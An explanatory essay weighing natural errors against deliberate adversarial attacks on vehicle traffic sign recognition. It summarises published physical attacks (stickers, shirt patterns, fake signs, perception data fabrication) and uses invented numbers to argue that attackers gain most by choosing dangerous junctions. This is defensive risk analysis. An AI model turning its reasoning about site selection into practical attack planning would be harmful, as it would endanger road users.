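# Natural errors and deliberate attacks as measures of risk in vehicle perception

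## How a misread sign becomes a risk

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the vehicle function that finds and reads road signs in camera images. Thirteen of the top 15 car brands in the United States offer it, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of commercial systems. Related functions read traffic lights and lane markings. All of these functions make mistakes. Low sun can wash out the image, a branch can cover half the sign, or the software can mistake a 5 for an 8. A natural error is a misreading of a sign, light or lane marking that nobody caused on purpose.

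An attack is a deliberate change to the scene, made so that a vehicle misreads it or behaves wrongly. Researchers disagree about how much attacks add to the danger that natural errors already pose. Some argue that they add little, because a vehicle on public roads has to cope with misread signs anyway. Others reply that an attacker chooses the time, place and target, and can make every vehicle with the same software fail in the same way. Both sides have to account for the several stages a wrong reading passes through before it can hurt anybody.

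### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a 50 km/h sign at the edge of a village. The car's camera records a stream of still images, or frames, and a detector marks the places in each frame where a sign might be. Distant signs are hard to detect. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) note that a sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 by 10 pixels. Their detector, part of a current system from the chip maker Qualcomm, therefore also uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Road signs have reflective coatings, so they return a strong laser signal even when the camera image is poor.

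The next step is classification. *DARTS* (2018), an early paper on deceptive signs, describes a simple version. The software cuts the marked patch out of the frame, rescales it and passes it to a neural network, which gives a confidence score to every type of sign it has learned. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the software accepts that type. Otherwise it discards the patch as a false alarm. So the software can get the village sign wrong by scoring "80" above "50", or by scoring "50" highest but too low to pass the threshold, in which case it discards the sign.

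One bad frame rarely determines how the system reads a sign, because tracking software links detections from frame to frame as the car approaches. On a set of difficult drives, Lazar and colleagues' detector found 73% of the signs when it worked on single frames, and 66% of its detections were correct. With tracking, those figures rose to 74% and 71%. Across all 221,068 sequences in the evaluation, the system missed 0.49% of the signs that people had marked by hand. That figure excludes signs it detected but misclassified.

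*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that many production cars go further than tracking and keep a sign in memory, once they have read it, until they have driven past it. Retaining a sign after the detector loses it can make a large difference. In *SoK*, a review of security research on automated driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three published designs for altered stop signs in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. All three were highly effective against the detector, but two never made the simulated car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The car had detected the sign from farther away and kept tracking it through the frames in which the detector lost it. This protection depends on a correct reading at some point in the approach, so it does not help when the error lasts the whole way.

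A car may read a sign correctly even though the sign doesn't apply to it. In the Qualcomm system, further filters sort signs into readable, unreadable and facing the other way, then use the lane layout from a map to discard signs that belong to another road. The system holds back signs more than 100 metres ahead until the car is closer. At 30 metres per second, 100 metres leaves about 3.3 seconds to react. The remaining signs go to the planner, the software that decides how the car will move.

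The car can also compare the camera's reading with a speed limit stored in a digital map. Van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025), in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, treat the two as complementary. A camera can pick up a temporary limit at roadworks that the map lacks, and a map still holds the limit when a lorry hides the sign. When they conflict, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which governs speed assistance in new cars, gives a physical sign with a number on it precedence over any other information in the vehicle. That makes sense at roadworks, but it weakens the map as a check on a false sign that somebody has put up.

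This is the first stage that a person in the car would notice. Under the European regulation, speed assistance always displays the limit and also either warns the driver or controls the speed. A common form of warning comes after three seconds if the car is at least 30% over the limit and after six if it is barely over. Speed control cuts engine power or applies the brakes. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, every version must let the driver override it. In systems that cut engine power, drivers do this by pressing harder on the accelerator.

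If the car has read 80 where the sign shows 50, the driver enters the village at 80 and hears nothing.

### Who is driving

The risk from a misread sign depends on who or what controls the vehicle's speed. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within a limited set of conditions, such as one city's streets, and a Level 5 vehicle would need none anywhere.

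A car that only displays the limit or warns about it falls outside this scheme, because the human does all the driving. The misread 80 is then a wrong number on the dashboard, which a driver who has seen the real sign ignores. The European Commission relies on drivers to do this. Its regulation makes the driver responsible at all times and describes speed assistance as a best-effort aid, so it tolerates a good deal of error. A system passes the road test if it has the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. The performance requirements apply only to signs without significant damage or covering, and they exclude fog, heavy rain, snow and direct blinding sun. The failure light need not come on when glare blinds the camera for a moment. The regulation lists vandalised and manipulated signs as expected difficulties, along with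 bad weather and misplaced signs, and relies on an attentive driver to deal with all of them.

Level 2 weakens that remedy. If the car sets its cruising speed from the signs it reads, it may hold 80 through the village until the driver steps in. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who is looking at a phone still has the role of driver and ought to brake, but may not do so in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

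A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, so a misread sign can affect how the car drives unless another part of the system catches the error. Waymo, the American operator, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, according to regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These cars have other ways to catch a misreading. Shen and colleagues describe detailed maps as the foundation of nearly every function in a Level 4 vehicle, and these vehicles usually carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. The absence of a driver therefore does not by itself make a misread sign more dangerous than it would be at Level 2, where the backup is a person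 who may be bored.

### One stop sign, three causes

A car may drive through a junction because its perception system never reported the stop sign to its planner. The sun may have been low behind the sign, so the camera recorded a dark shape against a white sky. The sign may have been lying in a ditch after a storm, a possibility that critics of the stop-sign scenario had raised by 2018. Or somebody may have put a sticker on it with a pattern that lowers the network's score for "stop" below the threshold; researchers have built and tested such stickers. In all three cases, the car meets the same crossing traffic and the likely damage is the same.

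The sticker is an adversarial example, an input that someone designed to make a machine-learning model err. An attacker can also make cars miss the sign without an adversarial example, by unscrewing the sign or pulling a bag over it. A deliberate change is an attack only if the person intends to make a vehicle err, so road crews who cover signs during works are not attackers. Security researchers call it a hiding attack when the vehicle misses a real sign, and an appearing attack when it reports a sign that is not there.

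Any claim about what attackers could achieve needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. At the junction, the attacker might want passing cars to ignore this one sign, be able to print and paste stickers but not touch the cars, and own a car of the same make without access to its software. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the inside of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not. In a transfer attack, an attacker without inside knowledge designs the sticker on another model and hopes it will also work on the car's model.

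### Average-case and worst-case risk

Glare, storms and stickers can all go into one sum:

R = Σ f(s) × p(s) × h(s)

Here, s is a situation, such as "stop sign, low sun, cross traffic". The frequency f(s) is how often the vehicle meets that situation, p(s) is the probability that it then misreads the sign, and the conditional harm h(s) is the probability or size of harm after a misreading. The sum runs over all situations.

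Car makers already use a similar method. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether someone can still avert the injury, as the consultancy Kugler Maag explains. The frequency rating corresponds to f(s), and the severity and control ratings together make up most of h(s). O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* adds that engineers combine the ratings into a grade instead of multiplying them into a single number. The grade determines which safety requirements apply.

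If f(s) comes from ordinary traffic, the sum gives the average-case risk, the expected harm when situations arise as they normally do. Worst-case risk is the harm when an opponent picks the most damaging situation within stated limits. The two can mix. A common method for hardening neural networks, which Yan and Yin describe, is to train the network to keep this quantity small:

average over images x of [ the largest loss L(x′) with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

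The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and x′ is an altered copy of the image x in which no pixel differs by more than ε. An opponent chooses the worst alteration of each image. The images still come from an ordinary collection, so the opponent cannot choose which junction the car is approaching, whereas a person with a sticker chooses both the junction and the alteration.

People who think attacks add little risk base their argument on p(s). It is well above zero even without an attack, so designers have to keep h(s) low whatever the cause, and a car that can cope with a sign misread because of glare should also cope with one misread because of a sticker. People who worry about attacks start from f(s). In ordinary traffic, a misreading coincides with a dangerous junction only by chance, but an attacker can choose the junction where h(s) is highest and cause a misreading there.

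The risk from overlooking a stop sign depends heavily on the traffic at the junction, as an example with invented numbers shows. A car passes 1,000 stop signs a year and has a one in 1,000 chance of overlooking each one. At 990 of the signs, the crossing road is quiet, and overlooking the sign leads to a collision once in 10,000 times. At the other ten, traffic is heavy, and it leads to a collision once in 50 times. Natural errors then cause about 0.0003 collisions a year, or one every 3,300 years of driving, and two thirds of that risk comes from the ten busy signs. The average risk each time the car passes a sign is about one in 3.3 million.

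If somebody then puts a sticker that always causes a misreading on a busy sign, every passage there carries a one in 50 risk of a collision. If attacks affect one passage in a million, they add about 7% to the yearly total of collisions. If they affect one in 10,000, they cause almost seven times as many collisions as natural errors do. The car and its error rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of attacks. Evidence about that number has to come from the scarce records of attacks in the wild, meaning those made with intent to harm or obstruct, outside research and authorised testing.

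Does a high rate of natural errors mean that attacks add little to the risk? Does the lack of recorded attacks confirm this?

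## The argument that attacks add little risk

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives about a page to an early statement of the argument that natural errors make attacks a minor worry. Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers that proposed defences for machine-learning models. Nearly all of them assumed a contest in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image from an ordinary collection and may alter it only slightly, within a limit like the ε in the training formula above. The defender wins if the model still classifies the image correctly. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, and Gilmer and colleagues asked who in real life would attack anything under such rules. One case they examined was the stop sign.

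### Knocking the sign over

The argument starts from the fact that stop-sign detection is imperfect, so a car will miss some signs that nobody has tampered with. Even a perfect detector would leave a problem, because signs blow over in the wind, some junctions that should have a sign don't, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them (a quick web search found many sellers). Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to build control systems that stay safe when the reading is wrong.

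An attacker who wants to cause a wrong reading also has easier options than computing an adversarial pattern, such as putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign, or knocking it over. Gilmer and colleagues include a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground and compare knocking a sign over with adding a subtle adversarial pattern. The pattern takes effort and expertise, and may not transfer to the software in the car. Knocking the sign over, which already happens, takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and in their estimate succeeds 100% of the time.

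"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that a classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads unaltered signs less well is not obviously desirable. It supports this with the "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will get the next input wrong by itself. On the road, such an attacker might rely on glare. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack more likely to succeed, and many of the defences the paper reviews do raise it. The paper's criticism is limited to defences against tiny perturbations. It does not argue that attacks on cars are harmless, and it urges researchers to study attackers with realistic aims and means.

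The stop-sign passage still contains two independent claims that matter for road risk. The first is that vehicles must tolerate misreadings anyway, and the second is that crude attacks work better than subtle ones.

### How far tolerance goes

Designers must make cars tolerate misreadings, but that doesn't mean they have done so. If they have, a good fallback lowers the conditional harm h(s) in the risk sum. If the fallback works equally well whatever caused the misreading, it lowers the harm from attacks and from natural errors by the same factor. In the invented example of the 1,000 stop signs, attacks on one passage in 10,000 caused almost seven times as many collisions as natural errors did. With a fallback that prevents 99 in every 100 collisions of each kind, attacks still cause almost seven times as many. Such a fallback can make the added risk from attacks small in absolute terms,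 which may be all a regulator cares about, without reducing it relative to the risk from natural errors.

Recent experiments give some idea of how well driving systems tolerate errors in perception. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three openly published driving programs in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They designed patches to make the car stop or leave its lane. Their attacker knew the internal workings of the image model but had no access to the rest of the program. Some patches caused the model to make errors but did not send the car off course. For instance, two of the programs compare the path that the model predicts with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two are too far apart. Patches meant to stop the car, however, often worked on more than one program.

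Others have also found that attacks can fool a model without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could have no effect on a complete driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), researchers put adversarial patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts to make a car stop for a nonexistent sign, a deliberate version of Gilmer and colleagues' shirts. In several tests, the model often detected stop signs where there were pedestrians, but the vehicle kept driving.

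This is real support for the tolerance claim, but I would not lean on it too heavily.

 

*Dynamic Deception* leaves to future work the question of why attacks that fooled the model did not affect braking. An unexplained safety margin may disappear with the next software update. Most published attacks have also never been tested against a full set of sensors. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 review, lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which only four had been tested on systems that combine several sensors. For the other 55, it is unclear whether lidar or radar would have caught the error.

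Making a car tolerate one kind of error can also make another kind worse. A car that brakes whenever it is in doubt is safer when it misses a real stop sign, but a false sign can stop it more easily. Similarly, the sign memory in many production cars makes it harder for attackers to hide a sign, but according to UC Irvine (2025), whose researchers tested such cars, it made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". Designers who plan only for natural errors would have little reason to notice this, since false stop signs seldom appear by accident where a sudden stop is dangerous.

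### Bags against stickers

If covering a sign with a bag is cheaper and more reliable than putting an adversarial sticker on it, attacks in general are more of a concern. Missing a bagged sign is as dangerous as missing a stickered one, and far more people own a bag than can compute an adversarial pattern. However, hardening a classifier against stickers achieves little if the attacker would have used a bag.

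A popular version of the argument is based on motive instead of cost. In the xkcd web comic transcribed in explain xkcd's *1958*, a character worries that somebody could make self-driving cars crash by painting fake lines on a road or dropping a cutout of a pedestrian onto a motorway. The character then realises that both tricks would also work on human drivers, and another suggests that most people aren't murderers. That may well be right, but it applies only to tricks that fool people as well as machines, such as the knocked-over sign.

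Unlike a fallen sign, a sticker that doesn't stop people from reading the sign gives human drivers no reason to report it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less conspicuous attack may be easier for the attacker to deny and may go undetected for longer. Suppose that a road crew puts a fallen sign back up after one day, while a sticker stays in place for 30. Even if only one passing car in ten misreads the sign with the sticker and every car misses the fallen sign, the sticker causes three times as many errors. These numbers are invented, but they show that success per car is the wrong measure for comparing the two methods.

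*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that look like advertising logos or graffiti to people but that a car detects as traffic signs. The paper prefers these patterns to defacing or faking a sign because they break no traffic regulations, arouse less suspicion, and can go on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. The legal reason is the weakest, because a court would presumably care more about an intention to cause a crash than about how the pattern looks. Wong and colleagues doubt that disguise matters when nobody is driving, so their attacker does not try to hide the patch, though passengers and passers-by might still notice it.

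The difference in cost may be smaller than it was in 2018. A researcher quoted by UC Irvine says that anyone with Python, image-processing libraries, a graphics card and a colour printer could make the stickers. But an attacker also has to find a pattern that works on the car's software, and without access to that software, this is harder than making the stickers.

Covering a sign with a bag also only works for attacks that hide signs. The crude way to make a car report a sign that isn't there is to put up a fake one, which is also cheap but visible to everyone. In European speed assistance, the map can supply the limit when a 50 sign is covered, but the sign overrides the map if somebody has altered it to read 80.

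An attacker cannot achieve some aims by covering a sign with a bag or knocking it over. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, describe an attacker who wants to divert a car to another destination while it keeps driving normally, so that the passenger notices nothing. They demonstrated this in simulation and on small model cars. Gilmer and colleagues' comparison is strongest for the aim they discussed, making cars crash at a junction.

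### When a robust model pays for itself

Gilmer and colleagues doubt the value of classifiers that resist attacks but misread more untouched signs. This tradeoff can be calculated from a graph reproduced in their paper, which compares three image models as attacks become more common. A buyer would have to believe that attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time to prefer the best hardened model to the undefended one.

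Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this kind of comparison into a general cost model for companies. It uses five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model on inputs that nobody has attacked.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks (a different quantity from the misreading probability p(s) in the risk sum).
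- z is the accuracy that a robust model gives up, so that its accuracy is A − z.
- cₙ is the cost of a natural error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error that an attack causes.

The ordinary model makes natural errors at the rate 1 − A and falls for every attack. Its expected cost per input is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

The robust model errs at the higher rate 1 − A + z, but attacks do not raise that rate any further. Its expected cost is

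cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Switching to the robust model therefore adds cₙ(1 − p)z in natural errors and saves cₐp(A − z) in attacked ones. Break-even comes where the two are equal:

cₐ/cₙ = (1 − p)z / [p(A − z)]

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the left side is 1 and the equation reduces to Ap = z. The robust model is worth using when Ap exceeds z. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Ap is then 0.95%, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

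One attack in every hundred inputs would be extraordinary on a public road. Take instead an ordinary model with 99% accuracy, a robust one with 98%, and one attack in a million inputs. Then

cₐ/cₙ ≈ 0.01 / (0.000001 × 0.98) ≈ 10,200

If attacks are very rare, even a small loss of everyday accuracy outweighs the protection a robust model provides. An error caused by an attack would have to be about 10,000 times as harmful as a natural error for the robust model to be the better choice. This is the strongest quantitative argument against worrying about sticker attacks.

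The answer depends almost entirely on p, the share of inputs that are attacked, though. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, the required ratio falls to about 100. In the stop-sign example, the attacker picks a busy junction, where a misreading is about 67 times as likely to end in a collision as the average natural one. At that ratio, the same robust model is worth using once attacks exceed about one input in 6,600.

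Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of training a robust model, D. They put the computing needed at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. Their printed equation has a minus sign in front of the cost of attacked errors on the robust side, which must be a slip, because those errors add to the cost. With a plus sign and equal costs c, the equation becomes

c(1 − A + Ap) = D + c(1 − A + z)

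and so c = D/(Ap − z), which is the result they state. If z is larger than Ap, no positive cost of errors is high enough to justify the robust model.

D must be a cost per input, like every other term, so it is lower for larger fleets. Suppose robust training costs an extra $10 million, and a million cars each read 1,000 stop signs a year for ten years. That comes to a tenth of a cent per reading. With A at 95%, p at 1% and z at half a percentage point, the robust model saves money if an error costs more than about 22 cents. The lost accuracy is therefore likely to matter much more to a car maker than the cost of training.

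### Testing the assumptions

The model's most obvious simplification is that attacks always succeed against the ordinary network and never achieve anything against the robust one. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) measured how two versions of the same network performed on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. One version was trained in the ordinary way, and the other had adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

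| Accuracy | Untouched images | Attacker knows the model | Attacker sees only its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial training | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

The hardened network loses 10.47 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, and an attacker who knows the model still fools it almost half the time. Under Raff and colleagues' assumptions, if both kinds of error count equally, the hardened network would become the better choice once attacks made up about 11% of inputs. With measured accuracies in place of the assumed ones, that threshold rises to about 18% for an attacker who knows the model and 21% for one who sees only its outputs. These percentages should not be applied to road signs, which differ greatly from small images with altered pixels. Still, the assumed accuracies clearly favor robust models, so using measured ones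 strengthens Raff and colleagues' conclusion.

Attackers with partial knowledge often fail against ordinary models too. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which these attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time. At a 33% success rate, the required cost ratio in the one-in-a-million example rises from about 10,000 to about 32,000.

Two position papers from 2025 share this low opinion of existing defences. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* describes even robustness to small perturbations, the field's toy problem, as largely unsolved. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* argues that defences with mathematical guarantees are not ready for practical use and may even harm security. The same paper also calls adversarial examples a clear and present danger that will grow as models enter systems people have an incentive to manipulate. These claims are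 compatible, because a company uses the break-even model to decide whether to buy a particular defence, and rejecting a bad one leaves the risk from attacks unchanged.

A fixed p is harder to defend, because attackers respond to what they find. If a robust sign reader defeats stickers, some attackers will switch to bags, and the benefit will be smaller than the equation predicts. If an ordinary sign reader proves easy to fool, p may rise. Raff and colleagues similarly expect that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their conventional security, so they think robustness belongs in long-term plans. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which would put a probable upper limit on p. Car makers that collect images from their fleets could do the same with signs.

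The model also treats errors as independent, in the sense that ten errors cause ten times the loss of one. Expected losses add up even when errors occur together, but the total is wrong if the loss from a group of errors is out of proportion to its size. Ten wrong frames scattered over ten approaches may cause no loss, because tracking fills the gaps, whereas ten in a row on one approach, which a sticker tends to produce, can hide a sign. Counting whole approaches instead of frames solves this problem, but ten cars failing on the same morning could still cause a greater loss than ten failures spread over a year, for instance if a regulator grounds the fleet.

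The average loss of accuracy also doesn't show where the errors occur. A robust model's extra errors could be mostly on faded signs beside quiet lanes, or mostly on speed limit signs outside schools at dusk. The value of z would be the same in both cases, but the harm would be very different.

### Whether the advice fits cars

Raff and colleagues wrote for companies in general and name several exceptions. They say robust models are worth considering where attackers stand to gain a great deal, where a company supplies models that other products depend on, and where people can take a deployed model apart to learn how it works. The last two describe much of the car industry, because a supplier may sell one sign reader to several manufacturers and anyone who buys the car owns a copy of the software. Raff and colleagues also class attacks on a model's inputs as realistic when the attacker has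 partial or minimal knowledge, and as impractical only when the attack requires full knowledge.

Many of their cheaper remedies assume that a company controls who can use its model, for example by asking for a credit card or watching for customers who behave oddly. A carmaker can't control what people put in front of a camera on a public road. Frequent retraining and hand-written rules would still work for cars. Retraining shortens the time that an adversarial sticker remains effective, and a rule could check what the camera detects against a map.

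Eykholt and colleagues' main complaint about attack research is that papers skip the reconnaissance an attacker needs, which usually means sending the model many similar inputs. In their tests, an attacker who saw only the outputs of the ordinary network needed about 63 queries on average, and a simple monitor caught that attacker in 76 of 100 trials. The argument is a good one when the target is an online service. But someone who uses their own car to test stickers in a private yard can make as many attempts as they like, and the manufacturer will see them only if the car sends the images back.

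In a short subsection of the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Ian Goodfellow partly disagrees with the others. He objects to judging security by how many inputs a model gets wrong, because an attacker needs errors that are easy to find and repeat and that many models share, and such errors can make up a tiny part of all possible inputs. Goodfellow thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He wants researchers to estimate the conditions a model will actually face.

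## What an attacker gains by choosing time, place and target

People who worry about attacks respond to Gilmer and colleagues mainly by arguing that an attacker can choose a dangerous junction. How much this helps the attacker depends on how much more dangerous the worst junctions are than the rest, and on how long the attack goes unnoticed.

### Ten bad sites

The next example, like that of the 1,000 stop signs, is invented, but it covers a whole fleet rather than a single car, which makes it possible to count attacks.

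Suppose that a region has 10,000 sites where cars must read a sign. At 9,990 of them, a misreading leads to an injury crash once in 100,000 times. At the other ten, it does so once in 100 times. Cars misread the sign on 1% of passes everywhere, and they make a billion passes a year, spread evenly over the sites. The average risk per pass is then

0.01 × (9,990 × 0.00001 + 10 × 0.01) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0000002

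or 2 in 10 million. Natural errors cause about 200 crashes a year, half of them at the ten worst sites.

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on the sign at one of those ten sites, and every car misreads it. The risk there rises to 1 in 100 per pass, about 50,000 times the natural average. Making the misreading certain raises the risk by a factor of 100, and choosing the site raises it by a factor of 500. If 1,000 vulnerable cars pass before the sticker comes down, about ten of them crash, so twenty such attacks a year would cause as many crashes as natural errors do. At a randomly chosen site, the same sticker would cause 0.02 crashes on average, and it would take 10,000 attacks a year to reach that total.

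In this example, local knowledge helps the attacker more than a perfect sticker would. The knowledge needn't be exact. An attacker who picks a junction at random from a list of 100 suspicious ones that includes the ten worst will cause about one crash per attack on average, so 200 attacks would match the total from natural errors.

The example is unrealistic in that each of the ten worst sites has ten natural crashes a year, which a road authority would surely notice and act on. That would leave an attacker with sites where a misreading is just as dangerous but hardly ever happens, perhaps because the sign is large, clean and well lit. If cars misread such a sign once in 100,000 passes, the site has one natural crash a century, and nothing in the accident records distinguishes it from a harmless junction. Designers who study natural errors will therefore learn little about this site, but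 an attacker can identify it by observing how fast the crossing traffic moves.

### Choosing the hour and the victim

An attacker can also wait for a good opportunity. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success reaches some threshold. If that chance varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day, an attacker who doesn't wait succeeds half the time, while one who holds out for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time and waits ten days on average. On the road, an attacker might wait for a wet evening with heavy traffic. A pattern on the back of a van suits this approach better than a sticker, which stays up through the quiet hours too and gives people time to find it.

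Choosing a particular victim is harder than choosing a site. At the worst sites in the example, a misreading still ends harmlessly 99 times in 100, so a sticker is an unreliable way to hurt one particular person. To harm a chosen victim more reliably, the attacker has to fit the false perception to the traffic around them. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes such an attack on cars that share what they perceive. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a vehicle beside the victim, frame by frame, so that it seems to be changing lanes and the victim brakes hard. The attacker doesn't know how the victim's car predicts other vehicles' paths, but has to plan the whole false movement in advance, and so tests it first on a substitute model.

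Not every attacker wants a crash. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) summarises possible motives listed by EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security. They include getting a driver fined for speeding, clearing the road ahead, insurance fraud, ruining a manufacturer's reputation and mass terrorism. Someone who wants to slow the traffic behind them will not look for the junction with the highest conditional harm. The factor of 500 applies in full only to attackers who want to injure people and know where to do it.

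### The inputs that decide the dispute

The number of attacks a year that would match the natural total is

200 / (cars that meet the attack × share that misread × 0.01)

At 100,000 passes a year, each site sees about 274 cars a day. If all of them are vulnerable, the invented example gives these numbers of attacks:

| Share of cars that misread | Sticker removed after 9 hours (100 cars) | After 4 days (1,000 cars) | After 5 weeks (10,000 cars) |
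|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 30% | 667 | 67 | 7 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |

If only one car in ten runs software that the sticker can fool, 1,000 vulnerable cars take more than five weeks to arrive.

The two attacks in the top right corner of the table would each cause 100 crashes at one junction in five weeks, but somebody would look at the sign long before that. If the police take the sticker down after the first crash, each attack causes only one crash, and 200 attacks are needed to match natural errors. A better sticker only makes that crash happen sooner. If the police blame the first two drivers and inspect the sign after the third crash, 67 attacks are needed. Discovery therefore limits the damage from successful attacks much more than the damage from mediocre ones, whose stickers may come down in a routine inspection before they have hurt anyone.

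The argument from tolerance rests on the natural error rate, but that rate affects the break-even point much less than the choice of site does. Doubling the error rate to 2% doubles the natural total and raises the break-even point from 20 attacks to 40. Moving from a randomly chosen site to one of the worst lowers the break-even point from 10,000 attacks to 20. Two people who agree on the error rate, the sites and the speed of discovery could still disagree about whether attacks matter if one expects fifty attacks a year and the other expects none.

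### Why a fixed attack probability misleads

The obvious remedy is to estimate how likely an attack is and put that number into the sum. American security agencies have long worked in this way. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the federal disaster agency, gives the usual formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticized a formula in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three terms, that its scores cannot properly be added together, and that a defender cannot use them to work out how best to spend a budget.

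The invented fleet shows how much the correlation between threat and consequence can matter. Twenty attacks, each met by 1,000 cars, affect 20,000 of the billion passes, so the threat is 2 in 100,000. Vulnerability is 1, and the average consequence of a misreading over all sites is also about 2 in 100,000. Multiplying these three figures together, and then by a billion passes, gives 0.4 crashes a year. The true figure is 200, because the attacks are all at the sites where the consequences are worst. An analyst who rates each site separately avoids this mistake but must still estimate how likely an attack is at each one.

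Cox's deeper objection is that attackers adapt to what they learn, so assigning a probability to their behaviour instead of modelling their choices can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose that the region rebuilds nine of its ten worst junctions until they are as safe as the rest. Natural crashes fall by 45%, from 200 to 110. If attacks had been spread evenly over the ten, a fixed probability for each site implies that harm from attacks falls by 90%. But an attacker who looks around first will go to the tenth junction, where an attack causes as much harm as before. The nine improvements do not reduce the harm this attacker can cause until the region rebuilds the tenth junction too.

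Brown and Cox take the objection further with hypothetical cases in which the estimate changes what the attacker does. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, rejects the bottom two as unlikely to work, and picks the middle one. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have zero probability. In another, the attacker is unsure what would work and copies whatever the experts ranked first. Their prediction comes true, but a randomly generated ranking would have come true in the same way.

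Past attacks can mislead too, even when the records are accurate. In a further example from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times in 1,100, or 46%, and attacks of type B 110 times in 1,011, or 11%. A defender would naturally strengthen the protection against A. The attackers know something that the totals hide:

| | Type A succeeds | Type B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
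| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for everyone, and type A looks easier only because skilled attackers have mostly tried it. If better protection against A leads both groups to switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A car maker could make the same mistake by comparing the published success rates of stickers and fake signs, if the most skilled research groups happened to prefer stickers.

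These examples do not prove that road attackers behave so cleverly. Some, such as a teenager with a marker pen, are unlikely to know anything about the car maker's risk assessment. But the examples do show that a probability estimated before a defence is installed may be wrong afterwards. A car maker deciding which defence to buy needs the probability that will apply once it is installed.

### Modelling the attacker

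Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence that leaves the attacker the least to gain. This removes the need for an attack probability, but it assumes the attacker finds the best response. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes that assumption. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed it in 2009 to fix the weaknesses of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. Conventional analysis cannot represent an opponent who thinks strategically, and standard game theory, which can, assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and aims.

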